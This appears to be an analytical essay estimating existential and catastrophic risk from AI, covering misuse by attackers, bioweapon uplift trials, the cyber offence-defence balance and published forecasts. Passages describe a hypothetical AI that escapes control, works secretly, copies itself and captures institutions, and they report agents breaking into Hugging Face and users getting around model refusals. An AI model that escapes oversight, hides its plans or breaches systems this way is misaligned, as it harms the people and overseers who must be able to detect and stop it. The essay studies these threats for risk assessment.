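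Leahy's mistake shows that a new weapon can arrive unexpectedly, but institutions may still be able to cope with it afterwards. After more than eighty years, only nine states have nuclear weapons. However, the rarity of the materials made it much easier for institutions to limit their spread, and a recipe for ruin would by definition not need rare materials. Nielsen's argument therefore depends on whether such a recipe exists. Nobody knows of one, and he admits that the debate still relies on toy models.

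### How many attempts?

A simple model shows why the number of people with the ability matters so much:

attempts per year = people able × share willing in a given year

Suppose that 1,000 people could attempt an attack capable of killing a tenth of humanity, and that one in a million of them is willing to try in any given year. On average, there would be one attempt every thousand years. If AI raised the number of people who could attempt this to 10 million and the share willing to try stayed the same, there would be ten attempts a year.

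Most attempts would presumably fail, and defenders would stop some of the rest. If s is the chance that an attempt would succeed if nobody interfered, and d is the share of those successes that defenders prevent, then:

catastrophes per year = people able × share willing × s × (1 − d)

The share willing is one in a million in every row of this table, and all the numbers are only illustrative.

| People able | Attempts per year | s | d | Catastrophes per year | Chance of at least one in 25 years |
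|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1% | 90% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0025% |
| 10 million | 10 | 1% | 90% | 1 in 100 | 22% |
| 10 million | 10 | 1% | 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 2.5% |
| 10 million | 10 | 10% | 90% | 1 in 10 | 92% |

Better defence can offset a rise in the number of people able to carry out a destructive attack, but it would have to improve a lot. If that number rose from 1,000 to 10 million, and defenders now fail to stop one in ten of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, they would have to cut that to one in 100,000 to cancel the increase.

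All four terms are poorly known. Nobody has carried out an attack on this scale, so we have no record to estimate s from, and only rough guesses about d. Experiments can help us estimate how many people AI makes capable of such an attack, but not how many would be willing. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide, but they would not all act every year. If each of the four terms could be wrong by a factor of ten, the result could be wrong by a factor of 10,000. We can therefore use the model to compare changes, but not to predict a date.

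Ability and willingness also affect one another. At present, most people with the relevant skills have spent years in training and have colleagues and careers, which probably discourages some of those most willing to use the skills for mass murder. If AI replaced the training, a larger share of the people newly able to kill on that scale might be willing to do it.

### Can society reduce the number of willing people?

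In this model, halving the share of willing people halves the rate of catastrophe, but the chance of a catastrophe falls by a smaller proportion when the rate is high. In the last row of the table, the chance over 25 years would fall only from 92% to 71%. Bostrom thinks the benefit would be smaller still, because we don't know whether it would take one willing person or thousands to devastate civilisation with a new technology. If the number required is equally likely to fall within each power of ten, over a range of three to six powers, halving the number of willing people covers only about 0.3 of one power (log₁₀ 2) and reduces the risk by 5% to 10%.

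He therefore sees extremely effective policing as the general solution to Type 1 vulnerabilities. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a camera and microphone, AI monitors the recordings for suspicious activity, and officers step in when it flags any. He does not discuss most of the objections, which he says are well known.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that the apocalyptic residual isn't a fixed group. He argues that totalitarian regimes and ideologies create many of its members, so even well-meant intrusive surveillance could radicalise more people. His main illustration is a character in a novel, which is thin evidence. Still, a policy that catches more attackers could easily backfire if it also creates more of them.

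Ćirković also thinks that researchers should map possible technologies and find the dangerous ones before anyone develops them. Scientists have done this at least once. Some were working towards "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of natural ones. When they realised that immune systems might not recognise such bacteria, several published a warning and publicly gave up the work. But these scientists had good reasons to care about the result, and malicious people can also learn from a warning which technologies are dangerous.

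### A cult with money and scientists

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had many of the resources that would-be mass murderers usually lack. According to Nielsen, it began in 1987 and had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, many of them educated and some with scientific or technical expertise. After the cult failed in politics in 1990, its leaders went from predicting an apocalypse to trying to cause one. They set up chemical and biological weapons programmes and bought a sheep station in Australia to look for uranium.

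According to one historian, the police later found that Aum had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill more than four million people. The cult's attacks affected thousands of people and killed dozens, roughly a hundred thousand times fewer than the sarin could have killed in theory. Aum shows that a group can have plenty of money, time and determination and still be very bad at killing on a large scale.

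Aum's difficulties are reassuring about AI only if the cult lacked something AI can't supply. Most members did not know about the weapons, so the leaders could draw on only a small part of their organisation, and they could hardly ask outside experts what they were doing wrong. A capable AI might have told them. However, Aum had trained people and still struggled, so better advice might have run into the same practical problems. One cult from thirty years ago can't settle how much advice matters, but experiments can help.

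### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. In the trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading large language models (LLMs) of mid-2025, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with safety filters switched off. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

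Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% and 12%, greatly overestimating what AI would add. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

But so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks, AI seemed to make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through most of the procedures. The trial is good evidence against a huge effect from mid-2025 models, but it doesn't show that they made no difference.

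Many people explained the result by tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes from doing something rather than reading about it. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found another explanation in the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models: the models had often given bad advice. One task began with planning on a computer, and the original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting an important part of it right. Only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

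Of those 29, 41% succeeded, but they may have been more careful than the others in everything they did, and this was only one of the tasks. Even so, the analysis weakens the most comforting interpretation of the trial. A lack of practical skill will probably protect us for longer than bad advice from AI, because new models can fix the advice within months. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), by a group of laboratory scientists, goes further and warns against relying on inexperience at all, since the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills.

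AI already helps novices much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The AI models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

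A newer trial provides limited evidence. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares novices using an early version of the company's Beam model with novices using Kimi K3, a rival model. They had five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus and no access to a laboratory. Reflection concludes that neither model gave material help, but the sample was small and had one large outlier. The company has begun early laboratory trials for more capable models.

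Reflection judged how much risk Beam would add by comparing it with Kimi K3. That is reasonable for one company, but if every developer compares its model with the best one already available, each release can seem to add almost no risk while the total risk keeps rising.

### Help for people who already know biology

Trials of novices measure how AI changes the number of capable people. AI could also make people who are already capable more likely to succeed, which matters just as much in the model. Making 1,000 experts ten times as likely to succeed adds the same risk as creating 9,000 more experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and recognise bad answers. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu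 virusuri periculoase* reports that Filippa Lentzos, a security researcher at King's College London, told The Guardian that AI amplifies the expertise of skilled users rather than removing the need for it.

Anthropic tests its models against two thresholds: CB-1, for help with making known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2, for help with making new ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. By its account, the model falls short of CB-2 because its weaknesses limit how well it can replace scarce human experts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had updated CB-2 in August, so findings from before and after that may not be strictly comparable.

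In November, Anthropic decided that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes the results of tests in which experts used the model on stand-in projects, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders thought reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The blogger agrees with the decision but complains that it is unclear what result would have crossed the threshold.

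AI now saves experts a lot of time, but it doesn't yet seem able to supply the judgement needed to make a new weapon. The time saved still matters, especially to a government that already has that judgement.

Some people have apparently sought AI help with dangerous viruses or toxins. According to Digi24, Anthropic reported five cases in September in which researchers in unnamed countries asked Claude for help with potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins, and some got around its restrictions after it refused. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that the company blocked them. The researchers' purpose is uncertain because legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics. Digi24 also describes an alleged plot in India in which a doctor and others asked chatbots about a deadly toxin, but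 it is unclear whether the answers helped them.

Companies' safeguards can also fail for mundane reasons. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that, for 11 months, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for a group of outside contractors, who exchanged 133 million messages with its models. Contractors are probably less dangerous than the general public, but a safeguard that can be missing for 11 months should get a lower value of d than its designers would give it.

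### Software may favour the defenders

Cyberattackers don't need a laboratory, so AI's skill translates much more directly into harm. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model found 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities in a test, though it may have seen some of them in training. But an unnamed security company said that one in six of the confirmed bugs the model found had been missed by every other leading model.

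The same skill helps defenders, who can fix the bugs they find. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, has worked with Anthropic throughout 2026, and one of its engineers says that each round of searching has left fewer and subtler bugs. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) that this should be a common pattern, in which attackers may gain at first and defenders later as both sides invest more.

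To see why, suppose that a program has 100 bugs, and that attackers and defenders each find any given bug with probability q. Attackers can use the bugs that they find and defenders miss:

usable bugs = 100 × q × (1 − q)

Attackers have 9 usable bugs at q = 10%, 25 at 50%, 9 again at 90%, and about one at 99%. Better AI on both sides is therefore dangerous in the middle of this range and helpful near the top.

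This assumes that defenders fix every bug they find and that everyone installs the fixes. If only half of the fixes reach the machines that need them, the formula becomes 100 × q × (1 − q/2), and the number of usable bugs keeps rising as AI improves, up to 50. Firefox updates itself on most computers, but a hospital scanner or a water pump may run old software for decades. The balance between attackers and defenders may therefore depend more on how quickly people update ordinary equipment than on who has the better AI. Quick updates can also cause damage, as CrowdStrike's faulty one did.

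Defenders also benefit if they get strong models first. Anthropic gives most customers a version of Mythos 5.2 that blocks high-risk security work, and organisations must apply for a less restricted version. The defenders' head start lasts only until someone releases a similar model without restrictions, the kind of proliferation that worries Nielsen.

### Defences against disease are slower

AI seems more likely to favour attackers in biology than in software, at least until countries have defences that work against almost any pathogen, such as good masks and clean indoor air. Attackers choose when to start, and people can't update their immune systems as quickly as they can update software. AI may help scientists to identify a new pathogen and design a vaccine in days, but people must still test the vaccine, make billions of doses and deliver them, while the pathogen copies itself without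 further work by the attacker.

Governments have begun to prepare. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab will use AI to speed up work on medicines and vaccines, and try to stop AI from helping anyone build a weapon. The United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, to "tempered praise" from experts, according to a *Science* report included in a Homeland Security News Wire reading list. Such rules could protect us even if AI gives perfect advice, because an attacker would still need materials.

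Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that limiting access to a dangerous capability gets harder as it becomes cheaper to develop, so society has to get better at avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and repairing the damage. The International AI Safety Report 2026 also recommends building resilience, for example by strengthening critical infrastructure, because safeguards on AI will sometimes fail. It leaves open whether AI will help attackers or defenders more in computer security.

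The delay between the first model with a dangerous capability and the first cheap, unrestricted one is therefore valuable only if people use it to prepare. A year is long enough to fix a lot of software, but probably too short to improve the air in most of the world's buildings. Bostrom similarly recommends speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, so that the protection arrives first.

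No single defence against bioweapons has to be perfect if there are several. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a proposal for nine layers. If each layer independently stopped half of all attempts, only about one in 500 would get through. But the layers are not independent, because a government with its own laboratories and suppliers could avoid several of them at once. The analysts conclude that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that a state programme mostly has to be deterred. Either approach might fail against a group like Aum Shinrikyo, which had enough money and expertise to get past some of the barriers, and leaders who wanted an apocalypse and would have been very hard to deter.

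## How much does the assumption change estimates of existential risk from AI?

If we assume that only active effort could cause a catastrophe, published estimates of existential risk from AI fall by between almost nothing and about half. The reduction depends on what each estimate measures and how much of it comes from AI takeover, which the assumption doesn't affect. Nearly all of these estimates are informed guesses, so seeing how people made them is more useful than looking for the right one.

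### Christiano's figures

In 2023, Christiano estimated a 46% chance that humanity ruins its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. AI takeover accounts for 22 percentage points of this, with 15 from systems that humans build and 7 from the smarter systems that those might build later. Slightly more than half of the total, 24 points, comes from outcomes other than takeover. Of these, 9 points are for most people dying for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism, and 15 are for other irreversible failures, such as a permanent dystopia.

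| What the world is robust against | Takeover | Most people die | Other failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 22% | 9% | 15% | 46% |
| Extinction from nature and accidents | 22% | Close to 9% | 15% | Close to 46% |
| Extinction from anything except takeover | 22% | 0–9% | 15% | 37–46% |
| Everything except takeover | 22% | 0% | 0% | 22% |

The weak form of the claim, in the second row, barely changes the estimate, because war and terrorism are both hostile acts. Christiano gave them only as examples, so his 9% may include some accidents, but probably not many.

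Robustness against extinction from any other cause lowers the risk estimate by at most nine points. The reduction may be smaller, because survivors of such a disaster might never recover. If 14.5% of these disasters led to permanent ruin, as in the earlier example that combined failure to rebuild with worse values, 1.3 of the nine points would remain. If half did, 4.5 would remain.

The last row rests on a stronger assumption than the commenter's remark about active effort. Terrorism is clearly active effort, and a permanent dictatorship would probably be the work of people who wanted power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the 9% comes from terrorism and a third of the 15% from people who seize power deliberately. Both risks would remain under the strong form of the claim, so the total would be 22 + 4.5 + 5, or about 32%. This is why 22% is too low for someone who doubts only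 that accidents and the by-products of war could cause a catastrophe.

Deleting the other dangers without reassigning their 24 percentage points also exaggerates the fall in estimated risk, because a world that avoids a ruinous war could still face a takeover. If we share those points among the remaining outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, the chance of takeover rises from 22% to 22/76, or 29%.

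Christiano warned that his numbers have about half a significant figure and that he might say 33% one day and 66% another, so a fall from 46% to 37% is well within that range. His figures are also old. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as now seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". If he has raised his estimate of takeover more than his estimates of other risks, the assumption would now remove a smaller share of his total.

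### The commenter's figures

The commenter who thought the world was robust first set aside 33% for outcomes that fit no category. They called this Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks we can measure from uncertainty we can't. They gave misuse of AI 10% of the rest. They then split what remained 40 to 60 between AI taking over first and people solving alignment first:

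misuse = 0.67 × 0.10 ≈ 7%

takeover = 0.67 × 0.90 × 0.40 ≈ 24%

good outcome = 0.67 × 0.90 × 0.60 ≈ 36%

The commenter's combined 31% for takeover and misuse is well below Christiano's 46%, but some of the unforeseen outcomes would presumably be bad too. If we leave those outcomes out and rescale the rest to 100%, takeover becomes 36% and misuse 10%, for a total of 46%, the same as Christiano's. The exact match is a coincidence between round numbers, but it suggests that the two disagreed much more about the source of the danger than about its size. Takeover makes up nearly four-fifths of the danger that the commenter named, but slightly less than half of Christiano's.

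The commenter's figures include no separate probability for accidents, or for war unless it was counted as misuse. They therefore rest on the assumption that the world is robust against accidents and can't be evidence for it. The commenter also gives unforeseen outcomes a one in three chance, which makes it hard to be confident that accidents are negligible. If a tenth of those outcomes were accidental existential catastrophes, they would add 3.3 percentage points to the risk, about half as much as misuse does.

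### Ord and one of his critics

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. He gave 10% to AI that doesn't share human values, about 3.3% to engineered pandemics, 0.1% to nuclear war and 0.01% to natural disasters. Most of the remaining roughly three percentage points went to other human-caused dangers, including unforeseen ones.

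Ord already treats the world as very robust against nature and nuclear war, so removing both would lower his total risk estimate by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Removing everything except AI would lower it from 16.7% to 10%. Someone who accepts the strong form would have to decide how much of Ord's 3.3% for engineered pandemics to keep, since such a pandemic could start with either an attack or an accidental escape.

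A critic of the book argued that Ord had greatly exaggerated his two largest risks. For an engineered pandemic to cause extinction, a pathogen that could kill everyone must be possible (which the critic put at 1%), scientists must become able to make it within a century (10%), and someone must make and release it (20%). Governments and medicine must then both fail to stop it (10% each):

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000002

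This estimate is one in 500,000, more than 10,000 times lower than Ord's. For AI, the critic started with a 50% chance that people build systems better than humans at nearly everything. The critic then gave a 10% chance to each of three further steps: such a system gains the power to dominate humanity, it has a reason to do so, and it either causes extinction or stays in control permanently. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.05%, which is 200 times lower than Ord's estimate of 10%.

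The two pandemic estimates measure different things, since Ord's also counts pandemics from which civilisation never recovers. The critic may also have made the later steps too unlikely. Governments and doctors would probably find a pathogen that could kill everyone unusually hard to stop. If each had a 50% chance of failing, the critic's estimate would be 25 times higher, though still only one in 20,000. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the first three steps, especially the 1% chance that such a pathogen is possible at all.

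The critic's view of robustness makes AI stand out more from other risks. Ord estimates that AI is three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics. The critic thinks both risks are small, but estimates that AI is 250 times as dangerous as engineered pandemics.

### Using history as a starting point

Forecasters can rely less on intuition by asking how often similar things have happened before. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff collected reference classes, or groups of past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might resemble. He used them to produce priors, starting estimates that people should then adjust.

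One of Freitas-Groff's classes contains other proposed causes of human extinction, such as asteroids, exploding stars and biological warfare, and gives an average chance of extinction of about 0.005% over 50 years. Another, which gives about 7%, contains arrivals of new species with unusual abilities. For example, around half of all species of very large animals died out soon after humans reached them. He also calculated lower versions of such figures by dividing them by the number of great ape or primate species, because he knew of no other ape or primate that had caused extinctions.

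The second class gives a risk more than 1,000 times higher than the first, and the choice between them depends largely on how robust one thinks the world is. Freitas-Groff points out that if humans are hard to wipe out, the risk from every cause should be lower, which is a reason to use the first class. But AI can pursue goals, so it is likely to do more damage than an accident, which is a reason to use the second. Someone who believes that only active effort could cause a catastrophe should therefore be wary of using asteroids to estimate the danger from AI.

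Across all of Freitas-Groff's classes, the chance that superhuman AI causes extinction by 2070 is about 4% using an ordinary weighted average, which a few large values can dominate. It is about 0.03% using a geometric mean, which gives very small values more influence. The same two averages for AI control over the resources that humans now have are about 16% and 26%. He expects existential risk, which includes permanent disempowerment, to lie between the figures for extinction and those for control.

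The control figures look similar to Christiano's 22% for takeover, but they measure something different. Several are shares, such as the share of wealth that governments and companies hold or the share of work that machines could do. An AI that controlled a fifth of the world's resources would be very powerful, but humans might still be able to take them back. The gap between the extinction and control figures is more informative, because AI could control much of what people own without overcoming humanity's ability to survive.

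### The forecasting tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risk. Its 169 participants included experts on various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade each other. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

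According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Hadshar lists the superforecasters' median estimates of catastrophe and extinction for each cause, and the ratio between the two shows roughly how robust they thought the world was.

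| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinctions per catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 1 in 6 |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 1 in 54 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1 in 80 |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 1 in 560 |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 1 in 12 |

A ratio of two medians is only a rough guide, and the pathogen figures come from a separate survey after the tournament, but the difference between AI and nuclear weapons is large. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that a catastrophe caused by AI was about nine times as likely to end in extinction as one caused by nuclear weapons. This fits the commenter's remark about active effort.

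The difficulty of killing everyone was one of the main arguments for low forecasts. One team called it perhaps the most common argument against extinction by AI. Another pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that about ten thousand belong to groups with no outside contact. An AI seeking resources or trying to avoid being switched off would have little reason to search every island and jungle village. RAND reached a similar conclusion three years later.

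Some forecasters answered that an AI could kill people in remote places as a side effect, for example by lowering the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, or by cooling the planet so that its computers ran better. Others expected AI to invent weapons that nobody has imagined. The side-effect argument is stronger in principle, because the AI would not have to hunt for survivors. But an AI that could change the planet that much without anyone stopping it would probably have taken over already.

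One team also argued that a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity is unlikely because people are hard to kill. That argument is much less convincing here than it is for extinction. Hundreds of millions of people live close together in large cities and depend on the same few sources of food, so a catastrophe would not need to reach remote villages to kill that many.

Superforecasters' low forecasts for AI also came partly from doubting that powerful AI would arrive soon, which is a separate matter from robustness. In a later survey, they put the chance of extinction by AI by 2100 at 0.225%, but at 1% if AI that could replace human labour arrived by 2070. Domain experts' estimates rose from 2% to 6% under the same condition.

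Later AI progress has undercut those doubts. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters had given this only a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and domain experts 8.6%. Across four such measures of AI progress, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and domain experts 24.6%.

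This is a good reason to raise the superforecasters' estimates of AI risk, but it doesn't refute what they said about remote villages. The tournament also gives us little help in choosing whom to trust, because the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the questions with known answers, and forecasters' accuracy had no clear link to their views on existential risk.

The format of the answer may affect estimates even more than who gives them. Members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the organisers asked for odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages. The format probably has less effect on experts who had already thought about the subject, but nobody had tested how much less. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had also attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long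 taken these risks seriously.

Discussion changed few minds. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Removing Christiano's 24 points would roughly halve his estimate, but the two groups' estimates differ by a factor of more than 160. So robustness against everything but takeover can't explain most of the disagreement, unless it also makes takeover much less likely.

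### Newer estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts. In a round from May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance that AI directly causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and 10% if it progresses rapidly. With rapid progress, the median estimate for a catastrophe on that scale from any cause was 15%, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. These figures include both takeovers that kill many people and disasters in which humans stay in control, so we can't tell how much of the 10% the assumption would remove.

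The panel's experts also forecast smaller disasters, giving a 62% chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. They most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure as the sources, and they considered the deliberate use of AI as a weapon less likely. So these forecasters expect plenty of harm that nobody intends, at least on a small scale. Some thought such events would lead governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity, which is an argument that the world is robust because it reacts to smaller disasters.

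AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, and asks them how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18.3% in December 2024. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the same question in 2023. Only about one in ten of the researchers invited to the newer survey replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to do so.

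People who work on these risks give higher numbers. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of leaders in the field gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. One put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Another thought that killing everyone was fairly hard, and that most of the danger came from later effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. By contrast, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

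Other studies use the word "catastrophe" for much smaller events. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each have at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. According to the University of Queensland (2026), which also worked on the study, such an outcome could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy. By comparison, a tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, and a computer failure could cause the financial losses without killing anyone.

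Axios notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others use it to mean a collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. The table shows how much the choice of definition affects an argument about robustness.

| Estimate | What it measures | Probability | Would robustness against extinction lower it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover, at any time | 22% | Only indirectly |
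| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within 100 years | 10% | Partly |
| Freitas-Groff | Extinction caused by superhuman AI by 2070 | 0.03–4% | Yes |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 | 0.38% | Yes, and it probably already has |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 10% | Very little |
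| AI Impacts, 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median 10% | Only the part about extinction |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction from AI within a decade | Over 10% | Yes |
| MIT | Over a million deaths or comparable harm, within five years | At least 10% for each of 18 risks | No |

Several of these people had presumably already considered how hard it is to kill everyone, so lowering their estimates for that reason would count it twice. The adjustment makes sense only for someone who believes the world is more robust than these people thought.

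### Does robustness make takeover less likely too?

The reasons for thinking the world is robust might also apply to takeover. If people are hard to kill and institutions are hard to break, both should hinder an AI that seeks power.

In an online discussion of AI misuse, one participant accepted that the world's robustness makes sudden extinction by AI less likely, but argued that it lowers the risk of takeover much less. A terrorist who uses AI has to stay determined, solve whatever problems the AI can't, and phrase requests carefully enough to avoid detection. An AI that had escaped human control could do all this itself. It could work for months, making money and gathering followers, and then train them to build a weapon.

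Such an AI might also be harder to stop than a terrorist, even after people had noticed it. It could be running in hidden data centres or copying itself across the internet. Shutting down the internet would be extremely expensive and might only delay the problem. The AI might not need a weapon if it could ally with a hostile government or take over a company that builds AI.

Some kinds of robustness could help a patient AI. A power grid or tax office that keeps running through a change of government would also keep running for an AI that had quietly taken charge. The more reliable these systems are, the more an AI gains by capturing them and the less reason it has to destroy them. It could still kill people later, as the Existential Risk Observatory argued in its reply to RAND, but it might not plan to. One published guess is that only about a quarter of takeovers would lead to human extinction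 within 300 years.

Ord's critic replies that gaining power takes more than intelligence. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan, who were not the greatest minds of their time, gained power by winning people's loyalty and taking over existing organisations. An AI without a body might struggle to inspire loyalty or fear, and its human helpers might turn against it. One team in the tournament added that several powerful armed forces would resist an AI that tried to take control of mines, computer chips and robot factories.

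Waiting also gives people more time to discover a plot. If they have a 5% chance of noticing it each month, it has only a 29% chance of staying secret for two years. If they have a 1% chance each month, the chance of it staying secret that long is 79%. The sceptic's case therefore depends on how well people monitor their AI systems and whether they could still switch them off after finding a problem. OpenAI took days to notice that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, which suggests that monitoring has been fairly weak.

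The examples of dictators show that intelligence isn't enough to take power, but also that someone with few resources can gain enormous power by capturing a working state. An AI might not need much loyalty from people, since it could pay them without their knowing whom they worked for. Robustness therefore seems a strong argument against a sudden attack but a weaker one against a slow takeover from within.

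The effect on the total depends on how much of the danger comes from each route. Suppose that robustness removes 90% of the risk from sudden attacks and 20% of the risk from slow takeovers. If half of Christiano's 22% comes from each, then:

remaining takeover risk = 11 × 0.1 + 11 × 0.8 = 9.9%

If only a tenth of the 22% comes from sudden attacks, about 16% remains. Christiano expected most people to die in half of the takeovers he imagined, but those deaths could come after the AI was in control, so we can't infer from his estimate how many takeovers would begin with a sudden attack.

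### What should people work on?

If the world is robust against everything except takeover, people who want to prevent an existential catastrophe should put nearly all their effort into alignment and into keeping control of AI. If it is less robust than that, they also need to prevent misuse and war, and to help societies withstand and recover from disasters. But the size of a danger doesn't settle how much effort it deserves, because some dangers are easier to reduce than others:

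value of extra effort = size of the danger × share of it that the effort removes

Suppose that a given amount of money could remove either 1% of the risk of AI takeover or 5% of the risk that most people die in a war or terrorist attack. On Christiano's figures, spending it on alignment would lower the total risk by 0.22 percentage points, and spending it on preventing war and terrorism would lower it by 0.45, so the second would be the better choice even though it addresses the smaller risk. If assuming robustness lowered the 9% risk from war and terrorism to 4.4%, the two options would be equally valuable. If it lowered that risk to 1.3%, spending on alignment would be more than three times as valuable. The 1% and 5% are invented, but they show that the assumption can reverse someone's priorities while lowering their total estimate by only a few percentage points.

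| What the world is robust against | Alignment | Preventing misuse | Preventing war | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | Largest single danger | Important | Important | Important for every kind of disaster |
| Nature and accidents | Little change | Little change | Little change | More for war and attacks, less for accidents |
| All but deliberate attempts | Larger share | Larger share | Smaller share | Mostly defences against attack |
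| Everything except takeover | Nearly all effort | Only if it also hinders takeover | Only if it also hinders takeover | Only if it also hinders takeover |

The tournament's superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, but they gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of 100 new researchers. When they had to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was spending anything on these dangers, they ended up giving nuclear risk the most. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at current levels of spending.

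The 59 people at the February 2026 meeting also wanted to shift effort, but largely towards a danger that the four kinds of work in the table cover badly. Nearly three-quarters wanted more work on the risk of humans using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. The group as a whole leaned very slightly towards less work on takeover by AI itself, mostly because of those who expected powerful AI to arrive later. Robustness against accidents doesn't justify neglecting a human seizure of power, because somebody would be working hard to make it happen.

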